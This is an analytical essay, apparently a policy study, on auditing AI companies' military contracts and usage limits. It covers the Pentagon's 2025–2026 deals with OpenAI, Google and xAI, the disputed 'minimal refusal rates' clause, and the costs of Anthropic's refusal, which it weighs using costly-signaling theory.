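The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team. Reviewers praised Anthropic's tests for dangerous behaviour and OpenAI's use of outside testers. But they objected that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, and that it was unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. If executives have the last word, the safety staff's motives may make no difference to whether a company releases a profitable product.

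OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other that they supported having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause too. According to the Future of Life Institute, each company would stop only if well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under verifiable terms. None said what would trigger or end a pause. Such an offer requires almost nothing of a company until its rivals accept, and like Anthropic's revised scaling policy, it is consistent with either a safety motive or a commercial one.

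Restricting a finished product is more expensive, because every customer turned away is a possible sale. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance. The institute counts Mythos among the models that companies judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. A company motivated only by profit might also have restricted the model, to avoid blame for a disastrous cyberattack or because exclusivity is good advertising, so the decision is only moderate evidence of a safety motive.

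Outside review of a company's safety arguments can be more detailed than a scorecard. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of catastrophe from models that automate research and development. It then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A company that only wanted good publicity would have less reason to invite detailed criticism and revise its argument. But Anthropic can correct a report much more easily than it can hold back a model, and the review did not cover military customers.

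Good conduct in one area doesn't guarantee it in another. A company could be careful about biological weapons, where a disaster would hurt everyone including its own staff, and careless about surveillance, where the victims are strangers. A costly decision in another area should therefore change our estimate of a company's motive for military sales, but less than an equally costly decision about a military contract would.

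### How to audit military sales

An audit of military sales should have a separate entry for each promise under each contract. A promise can fail at several stages, so the auditor should record whether the company wrote it into the contract, whether it built safeguards to match, and what the customer did. If the company did its part and the customer secretly broke the terms, the breach reflects more on the company's judgment or its power over the customer than on its sincerity.

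Auditors also have to turn the promises into questions that a coder can answer. Here is how that might work for four statements by the main companies.

| Statement | Evidence that the company kept it | Evidence that it did not | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic will not allow mass domestic surveillance | The contract forbids it and checks find none | The company learns of such use and continues to supply the model | Full contract, amendments, usage logs, complaints |
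| OpenAI can independently verify that its limits hold | Staff see alerts, investigate them and can stop the use | Nobody at the company can see or act on the alerts | Alert logs, access rights, reports by cleared staff |
| Anthropic adjusts its restrictions for a government customer only when it judges this acceptable | A written assessment comes before each exception | The company grants exceptions first and justifies them later | Dated requests, assessments and approvals |
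| Google weighs benefits against risks | Reviews come before bids, and some lead to changes or refusals | Reviews are missing, or never affect a bid | Review files, including those for abandoned bids |

Most of these questions are about what happened after signing, so the auditor needs more than the contracts. The auditor also needs records of the deals a company turned down, since signed contracts leave out its most cautious decisions. Someone with a security clearance would have to code the classified records and publish only the codes. To reduce favouritism, coders could work from documents with the company's name removed, though they would probably recognise some of the famous disputes.

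Audits should judge each decision by the promise in force at the time and by what the company could have known, as Supran and Oreskes did when assessing early doubts about climate change. They should score changes to a promise separately. Otherwise, a company could improve its results by deleting a promise it was about to break, and OpenAI's removal of its ban on military use would count as greater consistency.

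An audit also needs a separate code for missing evidence. In a hypothetical audit with 20 entries, the records show that the company kept its promise in 6 and broke it in 2, and the other 12 are classified. Counting the unknown entries as failures, as Wang and colleagues effectively did, gives a score of 30%. Ignoring them gives 75%. The true figure could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, and the auditor should publish that range. Because so much military work is hidden from auditors, an exact score would mostly reflect the auditor's assumption about secret contracts.

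Even an audit with perfect records would not show why a company broke a promise. The auditor would record the promise as broken whether managers never meant to keep it, trusted a weak contract, or did not understand an exception that the sales team had agreed to.

Li and colleagues could show that the oil companies' spending did not match their talk, but they could only speculate about why, suggesting weak regulation, the higher profits from oil and the benefits of a green image. Supran and Oreskes had internal plans to draw on. A 1978 memo said that climate research would have "great public relations value", and by 1988–89 Exxon's communications plan included the aim to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. These documents reveal much more about the company's purpose than the percentages do, and they are public largely because journalists obtained them.

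## Contracts and procurement records

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract records on the Pentagon's 2025 deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and reported on them in September 2026. The group has posted the documents on its website. They include the original agreements and later amendments, but the government blacked out much of the text.

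A contract shows what a company agreed to do more reliably than a press release does, because the customer can enforce it. It is also easier to misread, because a single word such as "intentionally" can narrow a prohibition, and a later amendment may have replaced the clause.

### What all four companies agreed to

According to The Intercept, all four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", in work ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information, including briefings on military missions. The Pentagon could also give the companies test data based on its problems and its plans for adopting AI, and the companies would tell officials how well their models perform and where the technology is heading. They would also send engineers and policy staff to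 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out responses to an imagined situation. Google was to lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use the technology.

Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest in the companies forecasting the risks of their own products. Khlaaf also told the outlet that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have tended to emphasise risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race. We would need to read the forecasts to see whether a company was using them to warn the military or to win more sales.

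Goodfriend contrasted the phrase "autonomous systems" with the companies' red lines. The phrase comes from a passage that appears in all four contracts, in which the Pentagon hoped the exchange would help refine models for "real-world challenges in areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". The government redacted the descriptions of the products it added later, so the passage doesn't show whether any of the companies is helping to build autonomous weapons.

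Anthropic and xAI accepted the same language on these points, despite giving very different reasons for their deals, so signing it is weak evidence of whether a company is led by safety or commercial motives. We would learn more from terms that only one company asked for or turned down.

A careful supplier might have insisted on independent testing. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* reports that when a Pentagon official was asked how the department had vetted the four models before making the awards, the official said it would assess the risks during prototyping and declined to elaborate.

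Amendments added to what the Pentagon was buying under the agreements, but the sums in public spending records barely reflect this, so they are a poor measure of how much military work a company has taken on. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a listing of OpenAI's award, shows that the Pentagon committed $1,999,998 at the start, the same sum as for Google. By the end of March 2026 the Pentagon had committed one dollar more and extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, though OpenAI had in the meantime agreed to put its models on classified networks.

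### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

One of the released OpenAI documents is labeled P00003, which in the government's usual numbering means a third modification. It expands the 2025 agreement, and the items OpenAI was to deliver include "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the document defines these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

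The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses, for example, to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. Khlaaf thinks that "minimal refusal" probably means few or no safeguards. The phrase could also mean something milder, since Anthropic advertises that Claude Gov refuses less when handling classified material. "Minimal" is stronger than "less", but the definition does not specify which requests the model should stop refusing.

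The dispute is about whether OpenAI ever agreed to this. OpenAI and the government signed a separate document on February 6, 2026, which indicates that OpenAI accepted the contents of an expanded P00003. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, executed contracts and told it to leave out drafts. None of the documents it received was marked as a draft. When the outlet asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that this was the signed and executed version.

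Hours later, after the outlet had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, then suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" and that the document might be a draft. He promised a full account but stopped replying. Days later the lawyer wrote that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

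OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the language, OpenAI had rejected it, and the executed agreement did not include it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Bliss's denial is narrower, since it would be true even if OpenAI had signed the clause on February 6 and replaced it three weeks later. Evans denied that too, saying OpenAI had never agreed to such language. The February 27 contract has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything beneath it.

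OpenAI's account is plausible. An official could easily have released the wrong file, and a false denial would be risky when the government has promised the real text to The Intercept, which is suing for it. But the lawyer had confirmed the document without hesitation, and neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon gave The Intercept the signed version, which would have settled the matter. The Intercept also has a conflict of interest, which it discloses, because it is suing OpenAI over copyright. The clause is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted but weak evidence that OpenAI agreed to it.

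Anyone who cites a contract should find out whether it is a draft, the executed version or the current version. A draft may show only what one side asked for. The executed version shows what both sides accepted when they signed. The current version includes every later amendment and is the one that governs what the military may do now.

An abandoned draft can be more useful for judging motives than the current contract. If OpenAI did strike out the clause, it turned down a request from an important customer when it had little reason to expect the public to hear of it. That would be better evidence of a safety motive than a public statement about guardrails. It would not be conclusive, because a company's lawyer might also strike out a promise of "minimal" refusals for being too vague to keep. The comments OpenAI sent back with the draft might show which reason it had.

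### Lawful uses and named restrictions

The Pentagon wants AI suppliers to accept an all-lawful-uses clause, which lets it use a model for anything the law permits. According to LexBlog, the department thinks the only usage limits on AI systems should be those in statute, and it planned to write "any lawful use" into its contracts.

A named use restriction forbids a particular use whether or not it is legal. If *L* is the set of lawful uses and *R* is the set of uses that the contract forbids by name, then

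$$\text{permitted uses}=L\setminus R,$$

meaning everything in *L* that is not also in *R*. The restriction makes a difference only to uses that are in both sets. If a contract forbids nothing except crimes, the customer may do exactly what it could have done under an all-lawful-uses clause, although the company may gain a right to cancel.

Under an all-lawful-uses clause, for example, the military could use a company's model to build profiles of Americans from the commercial location records that Amodei warned about. A clause that explicitly forbade such profiling would stop the military from using that company's model for it.

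The case for the Pentagon's clause is that lawmakers, unlike software executives, answer to voters. Even Khlaaf, a critic of military AI, partly agrees. She told The Intercept that companies are gaining power over decisions in warfare "that are ultimately state obligations". But laws can lag behind technology. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that some legal and policy experts see a possible gap in the law on large-scale analysis of Americans' data. An all-lawful-uses clause lets the military use any such gap until Congress closes it.

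One weakness of named restrictions is that a contract binds only the parties to it. Someone the military wrongly put under surveillance would probably never see the contract, let alone be able to enforce it. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, calls the present arrangement "regulation by contract", and George Washington University's *The Pentagon’s AI Contracts* (2026) summarises her doubts that it is well equipped to govern surveillance or autonomous weapons.

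Whether a restriction has any force also depends on the terms around it. These questions help in reading one.

| Question | Weak answer | Stronger answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the clause forbid? | What the law already forbids, or only "intentional" or "unconstrained" acts | A named use, even where it is lawful |
| Who interprets it? | The customer alone | Both sides, in a written definition, or a neutral arbiter |
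| Who can see a breach? | The customer alone | The seller's cleared staff or an independent inspector |
| What happens after a breach? | The seller may only end the whole contract, or must keep working during a dispute | The seller can suspend the forbidden use at once |
| Can a change in law or policy alter it? | Yes, because it refers to "applicable" law | No, because it stands alone or fixes a dated version |

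### OpenAI's classified agreement

OpenAI's agreement of February 27, 2026 lets the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", subject to limits that mostly refer to the law. In the excerpts OpenAI published, those limits are narrower than the red lines it announced alongside them. One red line is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract bars the model from independently directing such weapons only "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

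The main policy is Directive 3000.09, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike. If the Pentagon approved a weapon that chose its own targets, and no rule required human control in that case, the weapon would cross OpenAI's red line but might not breach its contract. The contract's limit on high-stakes automated decisions likewise covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

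OpenAI answers that its models stay in the cloud, and that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device. Keeping models in the cloud is an obstacle to using ChatGPT in a drone that has lost its radio link. But a model in a data centre could still choose targets for a connected drone, so the arrangement makes autonomous weapons harder to build without ruling them out.

On surveillance, the February text barred "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons’ private information". A government lawyer could argue that monitoring under any set of rules is constrained, or that records anyone can buy are not private. The March 2 amendment is much better because it covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The government can often buy such information lawfully, so the amendment appears to prohibit a use that the law allows. The Intercept's September statement that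 the deal "ultimately allows for any uses the government deems legal" describes the February excerpts better than the amended ones.

The amendment still has gaps. It forbids "intentional" surveillance of Americans and "deliberate" tracking, so it may not cover an operation against foreigners that also collects Americans' messages. It also opens with the words "Consistent with applicable laws". A cautious lawyer would read this as a reminder to obey the law, but others might argue that the contract permits anything those laws permit.

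It also matters whether the parties signed the contract wording or only agreed on it. *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (Axios, 2026) reports that the two sides had agreed on the new wording by March 3 but had not formally signed it. Evans said in September that the limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons were in "our signed agreement". The government released the February 27 version of the contract, which does not show whether the two sides signed the March wording.

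Neither of the two new clauses that OpenAI published includes the Pentagon's assurance that its intelligence agencies would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. OpenAI had another military contract at the time, a $3.5 million agreement with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's cyberwarfare branch, which Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*. Paul Nakasone, now on OpenAI's board, used to lead Cyber Command while he was also director of the NSA. HigherGov lists the contract as "AI platform training", running from October 2025 to October 2026. Cyber Command is a military command, not an intelligence agency, so the contract does not contradict the Pentagon's assurance. But limits that OpenAI negotiated in one agreement do not automatically apply to the others.

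The published excerpts do not specify who settles disagreements about what these words mean. In practice, the Pentagon's lawyers would first decide whether a use was lawful, and OpenAI could then object. The March amendment helps by recording what the department "understands" the surveillance limit to prohibit. OpenAI had earlier been reassured by its impression from the talks that the department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal. Officials can change their minds about that, but would find it harder to disown a definition in the contract.

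OpenAI's safety software and cleared staff give it a better chance of noticing a breach than Anthropic had. The software includes classifiers, programs that flag suspicious requests, but a classifier given a table of locations may be unable to determine whose they are or where the military got them. OpenAI's engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run military operations, so they would know more, but their job is to help the customer use the system. The contract's "System Oversight" section might explain how much authority they have, but the government redacted all of it.

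OpenAI says that it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms, "as with any contract". But Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that under the standard defence procurement rules, a contractor must keep working while a dispute is unresolved. Stopping could put the contractor in breach and damage the performance record that officials consult before making new awards. OpenAI's 2025 award is an "other transaction agreement", a flexible form that falls outside most of those rules, so the two sides could have negotiated better terms. The published excerpts include no terms on disputes or termination.

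OpenAI also says that the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so that later changes to them could not loosen its limits. The excerpts clearly support this for Directive 3000.09, because they give its date, January 25, 2023. They support it less well for surveillance. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are only parts of the statutes' names, and Congress has amended both many times. Phrases such as "applicable DoD directives" would normally mean whichever directives are in force. An unpublished part of the contract may specify the current versions of all these laws and policies.

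### Google's and xAI's terms

Google and xAI have disclosed far less. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that both accepted the all-lawful-uses clause before OpenAI did and removed some of the restrictions built into their models. OpenAI then accepted the clause for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's unclassified portal, but supplied ChatGPT with its standard guardrails, so it could still refuse requests. Someone reading only the clause would have missed this difference between the companies' products. OpenAI's choice is consistent with a safety motive, though supplying the ordinary product may also have been less work.

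Later, on May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements for classified work with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. According to MLex's *US DoD announces agreements with frontier AI companies for classified work* (2026), the companies would put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The phrase suggests an all-lawful-uses clause, but it summarizes seven contracts, any of which could contain further limits.

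It is unclear what Google's and xAI's classified contracts forbid, who interprets them, what remedy either company has, or whether a new policy could loosen the terms. Whether Google can detect a breach probably depends on where its model runs. If the Pentagon runs Gemini on the disconnected servers that Google offers, Google cannot monitor it from outside.

The Intercept points out that none of the Google or xAI documents it received has an oversight section like OpenAI's. This is very weak evidence that neither company asked for one, because OpenAI's section is in its classified agreement, and the outlet was still waiting for the other two companies' classified agreements. Those companies' silence is slightly more informative, because a lab that had won strict limits would have good reason to advertise them, as OpenAI did, whether it cared about safety or only about its reputation.

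### Microsoft's cut-off of an Israeli unit

Microsoft enforced its standard terms against a military customer in September 2025, when it announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The terms prohibit using Microsoft's technology for mass surveillance of civilians. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call had reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency, was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft brought in outside lawyers to investigate before making the announcement.

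Because the terms named the forbidden use, Microsoft did not have to decide whether the surveillance was legal under Israeli law. The services ran on its own servers, so it could switch off particular subscriptions and leave others, such as cybersecurity, in place. Microsoft was much worse at noticing the surveillance than at responding to it. Earlier that year, it had said its reviews found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Its president, Brad Smith, later credited the Guardian with information Microsoft could not have obtained, because it does not look at customers' content. Even the second investigation relied on Microsoft's own business records.

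The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The surveillance may therefore have continued without Microsoft after the cut-off.

The decision is only modest evidence about Microsoft's motive. Employees had been protesting its Israeli contracts for months, and the press had just exposed the archive. A company that objected to mass surveillance would have cut off the unit, but so would one that wanted the bad publicity to stop. Microsoft also had less to fear from its customer than an American lab has from the Pentagon, because Israel could not exclude it from US government work.

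Microsoft could act because it still controlled the service. A lab that gives the customer a copy of its model can't switch it off. Anthropic told DefenseScoop in 2025 that it does not share its model weights. But the Pentagon has been seeking more control over the AI it buys. Trope describes the Pentagon's August 2025 guidance on acquiring the rights to modify and upgrade AI systems, in some cases without the original contractor's participation. A customer with those rights and a copy of the weights could train away a refusal the lab had built in.

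### Missing records and indirect sales

A contract shows how the military is allowed to use a model, but not how it has used it. Two labs could sign identical terms, and one customer might use the model to write travel policies while the other uses it to choose targets. The records of both uses may be classified. Signing is still evidence of the risk a lab was prepared to accept.

Some contracts are also missing from public view. The Pentagon confirmed to Poulson that it had removed records of roughly $200 million in AI surveillance contracts from the public database (*Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records*). The contracts included one for $142 million with ECS Federal, a staffing company, for Project Maven. An official cited national security exceptions in the procurement rules. Secrecy may be justified in such cases, but it means that finding no contract is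 poor evidence that a company made no sale.

Sales through intermediaries are even harder to trace. According to The Intercept (2024), Microsoft began selling OpenAI's GPT-4 to defence customers in June 2023, when OpenAI's usage policy still banned "military and warfare" uses. US Africa Command later sought to buy Microsoft's cloud services, including OpenAI's tools, without considering other vendors, because it believed no other cloud could meet its needs. TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians* reports that the Pentagon's access through Microsoft was not subject to OpenAI's policies.

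OpenAI could have kept every promise in its own contracts while the military used its models for work that OpenAI's policy prohibited. To judge whether OpenAI was responsible for the sales to the military, an outsider would need to read its licence with Microsoft, particularly to see whether it gave OpenAI any right to object to a military customer.

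## The 2026 refusal and what it cost

A signed contract rarely shows how much a company would give up to keep a limit on use. Anthropic had to decide that in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that it drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it. How much we can infer about Anthropic's motive from the refusal depends mainly on what the company expected to lose.

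### When a cost makes a signal believable

The economist Michael Spence explained in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how an expensive act can reveal what words can't. In his example, some applicants are worth 2 to an employer and others are worth 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Education does nothing for anyone's productivity, but productive people find it easier. An amount of education $y$ costs them only $y/2$, while it costs the others $y$. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a required amount $y^*$ and 1 to everyone else, so reaching it brings a raise of 1. Productive applicants will study if $y^*/2<1$, and the others won't bother if $y^*>1$. Only the productive applicants study when

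$$1<y^*<2.$$

If the requirement were below 1, everybody would meet it and a degree would be no evidence of anything. If it were above 2, nobody would meet it.

A company that refuses a contract loses the same money whatever its motive. But a safety-led company also gets something it values, because its model stays out of a harmful use. Let $L$ be the loss the company expects, $B$ the benefit it expects from a better reputation, and $V$ the value a safety-led company places on avoiding the harm. A commercial company refuses only if $B>L$, while a safety-led one refuses if $B+V>L$. A refusal therefore distinguishes the two only when

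$$B<L<B+V.$$

If the good publicity is worth more than the contract, both companies refuse and we learn nothing about their motives.

James Fearon applied similar reasoning to governments in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997). A government that wants a rival to believe it will fight can sink costs, for example by building up its forces, which is expensive whether or not it fights. It can also tie its hands with a public threat, which does it little harm unless it backs down and its citizens punish it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

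Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied these ideas to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), published by CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They used four kinds of costly signal that a political science paper, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, had described for disputes between states. Anthropic's refusal had elements of all four.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example for an AI developer | In Anthropic's refusal |
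|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it backs down | A public promise to test its models | Embarrassment if it gave in after publishing its refusal |
| Sunk cost | At the start, with no way to recover it | Building a testing facility | Legal fees |
| Instalment cost | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing to let others verify its systems | Pentagon sales lost each year |
| Reducible cost | At the start, but it may earn the money back | Making models easier to interpret | Early lost sales, if new customers later replace them |

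In their case study of companies, Toner and her co-authors looked at two decisions. OpenAI published a "system card", a document about GPT-4's risks and how the company had tested for them. Toner and her co-authors thought that the rush OpenAI had set off by releasing ChatGPT a few months earlier overshadowed this signal of its commitment to safety. Anthropic held back its first version of Claude until a competitor had released a similar product. They found this signal credible because Anthropic gave up possible revenue to avoid speeding up the race. Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time, so loyalty to her own company can't explain the praise for its rival.

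That delay is still weaker evidence than it looks. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) examines how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it represents. A delay is easy to fake, because a company whose product isn't ready can claim it is being cautious. Nobody knows how much Anthropic would have earned by releasing earlier, either. In 2026, by contrast, it had a paying customer, a written demand and a deadline.

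### From the demand to the exclusion

The dispute began in fall 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept an all-lawful-uses clause. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. From early December, Amodei exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

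On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services. That month, Amodei published a long essay calling for a hard line against abuses of AI within democracies. By February, newspapers were reporting both sides' positions.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but he gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department or any other agency. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the limits by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it considers essential.

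Amodei published his refusal on February 26 but did not end the talks (O'Brien, 2026). At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its classified agreement within hours.

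Hegseth formally made the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received the letter the next day. The designation excluded Anthropic from supplying national security systems, which is much narrower than the boycott Hegseth had announced online. The department's chief information officer then ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. In September, Anthropic was still the only American company to have received such a designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*.

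Anthropic went to court on March 9. The California court suspended the government's measures on March 26, but in April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another law. Anthropic was therefore shut out of Pentagon contracts but could still work for other agencies, as MeriTalk reported. The California court ruled for Anthropic in August, and the appeals court ruled for the Pentagon on September 25, as Huamani reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) that it would probably agree.

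By mid-June, six weeks after its agreements with seven other companies, the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026). The estimate for classified systems was about 90% by September.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon's main argument was that it must determine what its AI tools can safely do, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes its position. The argument that elected politicians should decide doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two limits were sensible, because another company's limits might not be.

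A supplier's limits could also cause trouble during an operation. Michael told the court that in a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the department would need to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond a limit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations apart from its usage limits. But if Michael remembered the meeting correctly, the department might have to call for permission during an urgent threat, which would be a bad way to handle one.

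The Pentagon also worried about what Anthropic might do next. Nobody can fully inspect how a model like Claude arrives at its answers, so the department feared that a developer could train its own moral judgments into a model without the military noticing. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Military planners have good reason to prefer suppliers whose terms won't change, and to avoid depending on a single supplier.

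Anthropic replied that it wasn't trying to run military operations. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. In his view, a supplier can say what its product is unfit for. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making AI reliable enough for autonomous weapons, but the department had not accepted. On surveillance, Anthropic thought obeying the law wasn't enough, because the law had not caught up with AI. It also warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

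The two limits had applied throughout Claude's military use, and the department had still given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

The argument about authority is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Amodei accepted it was entitled to do. It is not a reason for a company that makes boots for the army to stop using Claude for its accounts. But Anthropic's surveillance limit is also a view about what the government should be allowed to do, as well as a warning about an unfit product, and democracies usually settle such questions through legislation.

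### What Anthropic stood to lose

On February 26, the loss Anthropic could be fairly sure of was small. Its 2025 award had a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. According to Particle News, the company reported annualised revenue (a year's revenue at the current rate of sales) of roughly $14 billion that month. The award was worth at most about 0.7% of that, and probably less, because the Pentagon had initially committed only about $2 million each to Google and OpenAI, whose awards had the same ceiling.

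Hegseth had threatened a much bigger loss. In court filings in March, Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Pentagon work alone might be at risk. The government's actions as a whole could cost "multiple billions", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

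| Loss counted | Amount | Share of $14 billion | What the refusal would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2025 award, at its ceiling | $100 million a year | 0.7% | Very little, because a small gain in reputation could repay it |
| All work for the Pentagon | Hundreds of millions in 2026 | Roughly 1–6% | Some evidence against a purely commercial motive |
| All the government's actions, including frightened customers | Multiple billions in 2026 | At least 14% | Strong evidence against a purely commercial motive, if Anthropic expected the loss |

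The last two percentages are probably too high. Anthropic was growing fast, so its managers would have expected to earn far more than $14 billion in 2026.

Rao's estimates also came after the refusal, when Anthropic needed to convince a judge that it faced serious harm. Four days before the lawsuit, when the company needed to reassure its customers, Amodei (2026) told them in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the "vast majority" would be unaffected. Both statements can be true, because the letter was narrow and Rao was allowing for customers who interpreted it broadly, but each suited its audience. The appeals court took a calmer view in April, describing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*).

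To judge the motive, we need to know how likely Amodei thought it was that Hegseth would carry out his threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic expected to lose another $3 billion if he did, and that refusing would improve its reputation by an amount worth $500 million. If $p$ is the probability that the threat was real, the expected loss in billions of dollars is

$$L=0.1+3p.$$

A purely commercial company would refuse only if this came to less than $0.5 billion, so $p$ would have to be below about 13%. If it thought the chance was 50%, it would expect to lose $1.6 billion and would give in.

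Amodei had some reason to think Hegseth was bluffing. As far as Anthropic knew, the government had never used the designation against an American company. Hegseth was also threatening to declare Claude essential to national security, and Amodei called the two threats "inherently contradictory". But Hegseth had made the threats in person and set a deadline down to the hour, so a sensible executive would have thought he was well over 13% likely to follow through. Anthropic could also hope that a court would undo the damage, which lowers the expected loss somewhat. With these invented sums, the refusal is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not care only about money. It would be much weaker evidence if Anthropic had valued its reputation at $2 billion.

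After February 27, Amodei knew the threat was real. Michael was still trying to reach a deal on March 4, so Anthropic had at least a few days in which it might have reduced the damage by dropping its limits, but it kept them. That is stronger evidence of a safety motive than the original refusal, because a company that had only mistaken the threat for a bluff would have had good reason to reconsider. Keeping the limits after the talks ended is weaker evidence, since it isn't clear that giving in would still have brought the business back.

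### What the refusal cost in the end

Some of the damage came quickly. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the government's actions. A partner with a multi-million-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) that it was "a nightmare situation for Anthropic", because companies would pause projects.

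The damage from the refusal didn't show up in Anthropic's total sales. By June, annualised revenue had reached $47 billion and investors had valued the company at about $965 billion, more than OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, although growth had slowed and the company had returned to an operating loss. At that rate, the $100 million a year from the Pentagon would have been about 0.15% of annual revenue.

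This doesn't show that the refusal cost Anthropic nothing, because the company might have grown even faster without the dispute. The California court also blocked the widest measures within a month, so we never found out whether Rao's fears were justified. In the prospectus for its planned public share sale, Anthropic still warned of possible "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also told investors that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies have to warn investors about such risks, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic actually lost revenue.

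One possible consequence of the refusal is especially hard to assess. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers to make sure it complied. The government later lifted the restrictions. Officials might have treated a friendlier company more gently, but the prospectus describes the restrictions as a separate event, and nobody has shown a connection to the refusal.

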